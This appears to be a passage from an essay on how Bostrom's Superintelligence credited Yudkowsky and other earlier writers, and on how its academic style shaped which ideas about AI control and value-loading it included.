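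Bostrom names Yudkowsky in the main text when quoting him, as in the passage about the village idiot and Einstein and the definition of CEV. He credits Yudkowsky's other ideas only in the endnotes. Box 11 condenses a central part of *Creating Friendly AI*, and its note consists of Yudkowsky's name and the year 2001. Another note lists him with five other researchers whose ideas contributed to the framework for value learning. Bostrom treats others the same way, crediting Dewey's formula and Christiano's version of indirect normativity in notes.

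The bibliography lists 20 works by Bostrom alone and seven more with him as first author, one of them written with Yudkowsky. It lists 11 works by Hanson and three by Omohundro. Bostrom also cites at least five works by Yudkowsky alone: the 2001 monograph, the page on the AI-box experiment, the paper on CEV, the 2008 book chapter and a 2011 paper on the complexity of values.

Few of these entries are forum or blog posts: one of Bostrom's 20, one of Hanson's 11, and none of Omohundro's. Bostrom was willing to cite such sources, since the bibliography also includes a LessWrong comment by Karnofsky and posts there by people with no academic reputation in the field. But Hanson's one blog post dates from 2009, and no entry under his name covers the 2008 debate, so a reader who turned from the chapter on takeoff speed to Hanson's entries would not find his reply to the theory that Bostrom was developing.

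Such counts are a poor measure of influence, because *Creating Friendly AI* and a Gallup poll about general knowledge each count as one entry. Dates can also mislead. Bostrom listed his paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" under its 2006 reprint, which makes it look eight years newer than it is.

Bostrom's citations are honest but spread out. A patient reader can use them to trace many particular ideas, but Bostrom never says how much of the general argument Yudkowsky had already put together. A page on the history of the subject would have answered much of the complaint. Yudkowsky expressed no resentment about its absence in his short wiki description of the book, *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, where he called the book "the original only book-form introduction" to the basics of AI alignment theory.

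### What changed at a university press

In 1998 Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing for people who already took superintelligence seriously. Yudkowsky compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom replied that people should try to get into the driver's seat. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had to persuade readers who might think the subject absurd.

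Bostrom chose drier terms. He dropped "singularity" and mostly replaced the question of how to make an AI Friendly with the "control problem" and the "value-loading problem". The new terms describe a task without suggesting that a reader has to join a movement to work on it. He also connected the subject to problems academics already recognised, such as how an employer can trust an agent, whether moral beliefs motivate people, and what an ideal observer would approve of.

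He sorted proposals into types, whereas the forums had mostly argued about one person's plan at a time. The book's 13 tables include one each for control methods, tripwires and techniques for giving an AI its values. Sorting proposals makes gaps easier to notice, because one that fails can be compared with similar ones. But it also splits up designs whose parts were meant to work together, as happened to *Creating Friendly AI*.

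In his preface (p. viii), Bostrom listed eight of his favourite qualifiers, from "possibly" to "almost certainly", and said that he had placed each one with care. He thought that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but that the alternative views in print were substantially worse. Brundage called the book "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects and thought this suited such a young field. Goertzel read the same sentences and still thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the danger, so the qualifiers in individual sentences evidently did not determine how readers took the argument as a whole.

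Goertzel compared the book with Chalmers's 2010 article, which had restated Vinge's and Kurzweil's informal arguments in the style of analytic philosophy. He thought this added something. For example, Chalmers had made clear that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a precise definition of intelligence, as long as some of the important abilities can keep improving. By this standard, Bostrom also added something, because he drew distinctions, such as the one between gaining a decisive advantage and using it, that let readers reject one step without rejecting the whole argument.

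But Goertzel saw a drawback in the calmer tone. He thought Yudkowsky's plainer and more extreme statements made it easier to see what both men were claiming, including that it might be best for a small elite group to develop advanced AI in secret. Bostrom gave this some support in an endnote, where he wrote that if a single government oversaw the project, one nation might monopolise the gains, and that this seemed worse than having "unaccountable altruists" make sure that everyone benefited (p. 302). He was comparing two outcomes, not recommending a secret project, but the remark would have attracted more argument in the main text.

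The academic form also affected whose earlier work reviewers noticed. Brundage credited Yudkowsky with the comparison between Einstein and the village idiot, but Brundage's list of earlier work on the subject omits the mailing lists, blogs and online monographs where Yudkowsky had published most of his work.

### Whether the style decided which ideas went in

Bostrom probably didn't select ideas to suit Oxford University Press, since he kept the strangest ones. These include an AI that cooperates because it suspects it is living in a simulation, and another that takes its values from superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. He also opened the book with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl. Yet he left out MIRI's work on Löb's theorem, which is conventional mathematical logic, and Hanson's argument from the economics of innovation, which would have looked respectable in a university.

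A simpler explanation is that Bostrom kept what he thought was correct. His 1998 messages to the Extropians list support this, because he had no academic reviewer to please there and was already arguing that intelligence doesn't bring good motives, that people should choose a superintelligence's values, and that precautions could justify a delay. The 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI and the 2012 paper on motivation repeated the claim about intelligence and motives for academic readers before the book came out.

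This explanation is incomplete, because Bostrom also gave much space to proposals he thought would fail. He included fixed moral rules and rewards for making people smile because readers can learn from their failures. He seems to have considered whether an idea helped explain the control problem, as well as whether it was true. That would explain why he included the smile-maximizer, but not why he left out Goertzel's AI Nanny, which raises the obvious problem of how to make a temporary ruler step down. Bostrom didn't give his reasons for such omissions in the book, so we can only guess at them.

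Style probably mattered more to how opponents appear. Yudkowsky had attacked Hibbard by name, and Hibbard had answered. Bostrom needed only an example of a type of failure, and the one work by Hibbard in his bibliography is a 2011 paper about measuring intelligence. A reader who follows the references from "Make us smile" will not find the plan that began the argument, or Hibbard's later revision of it.
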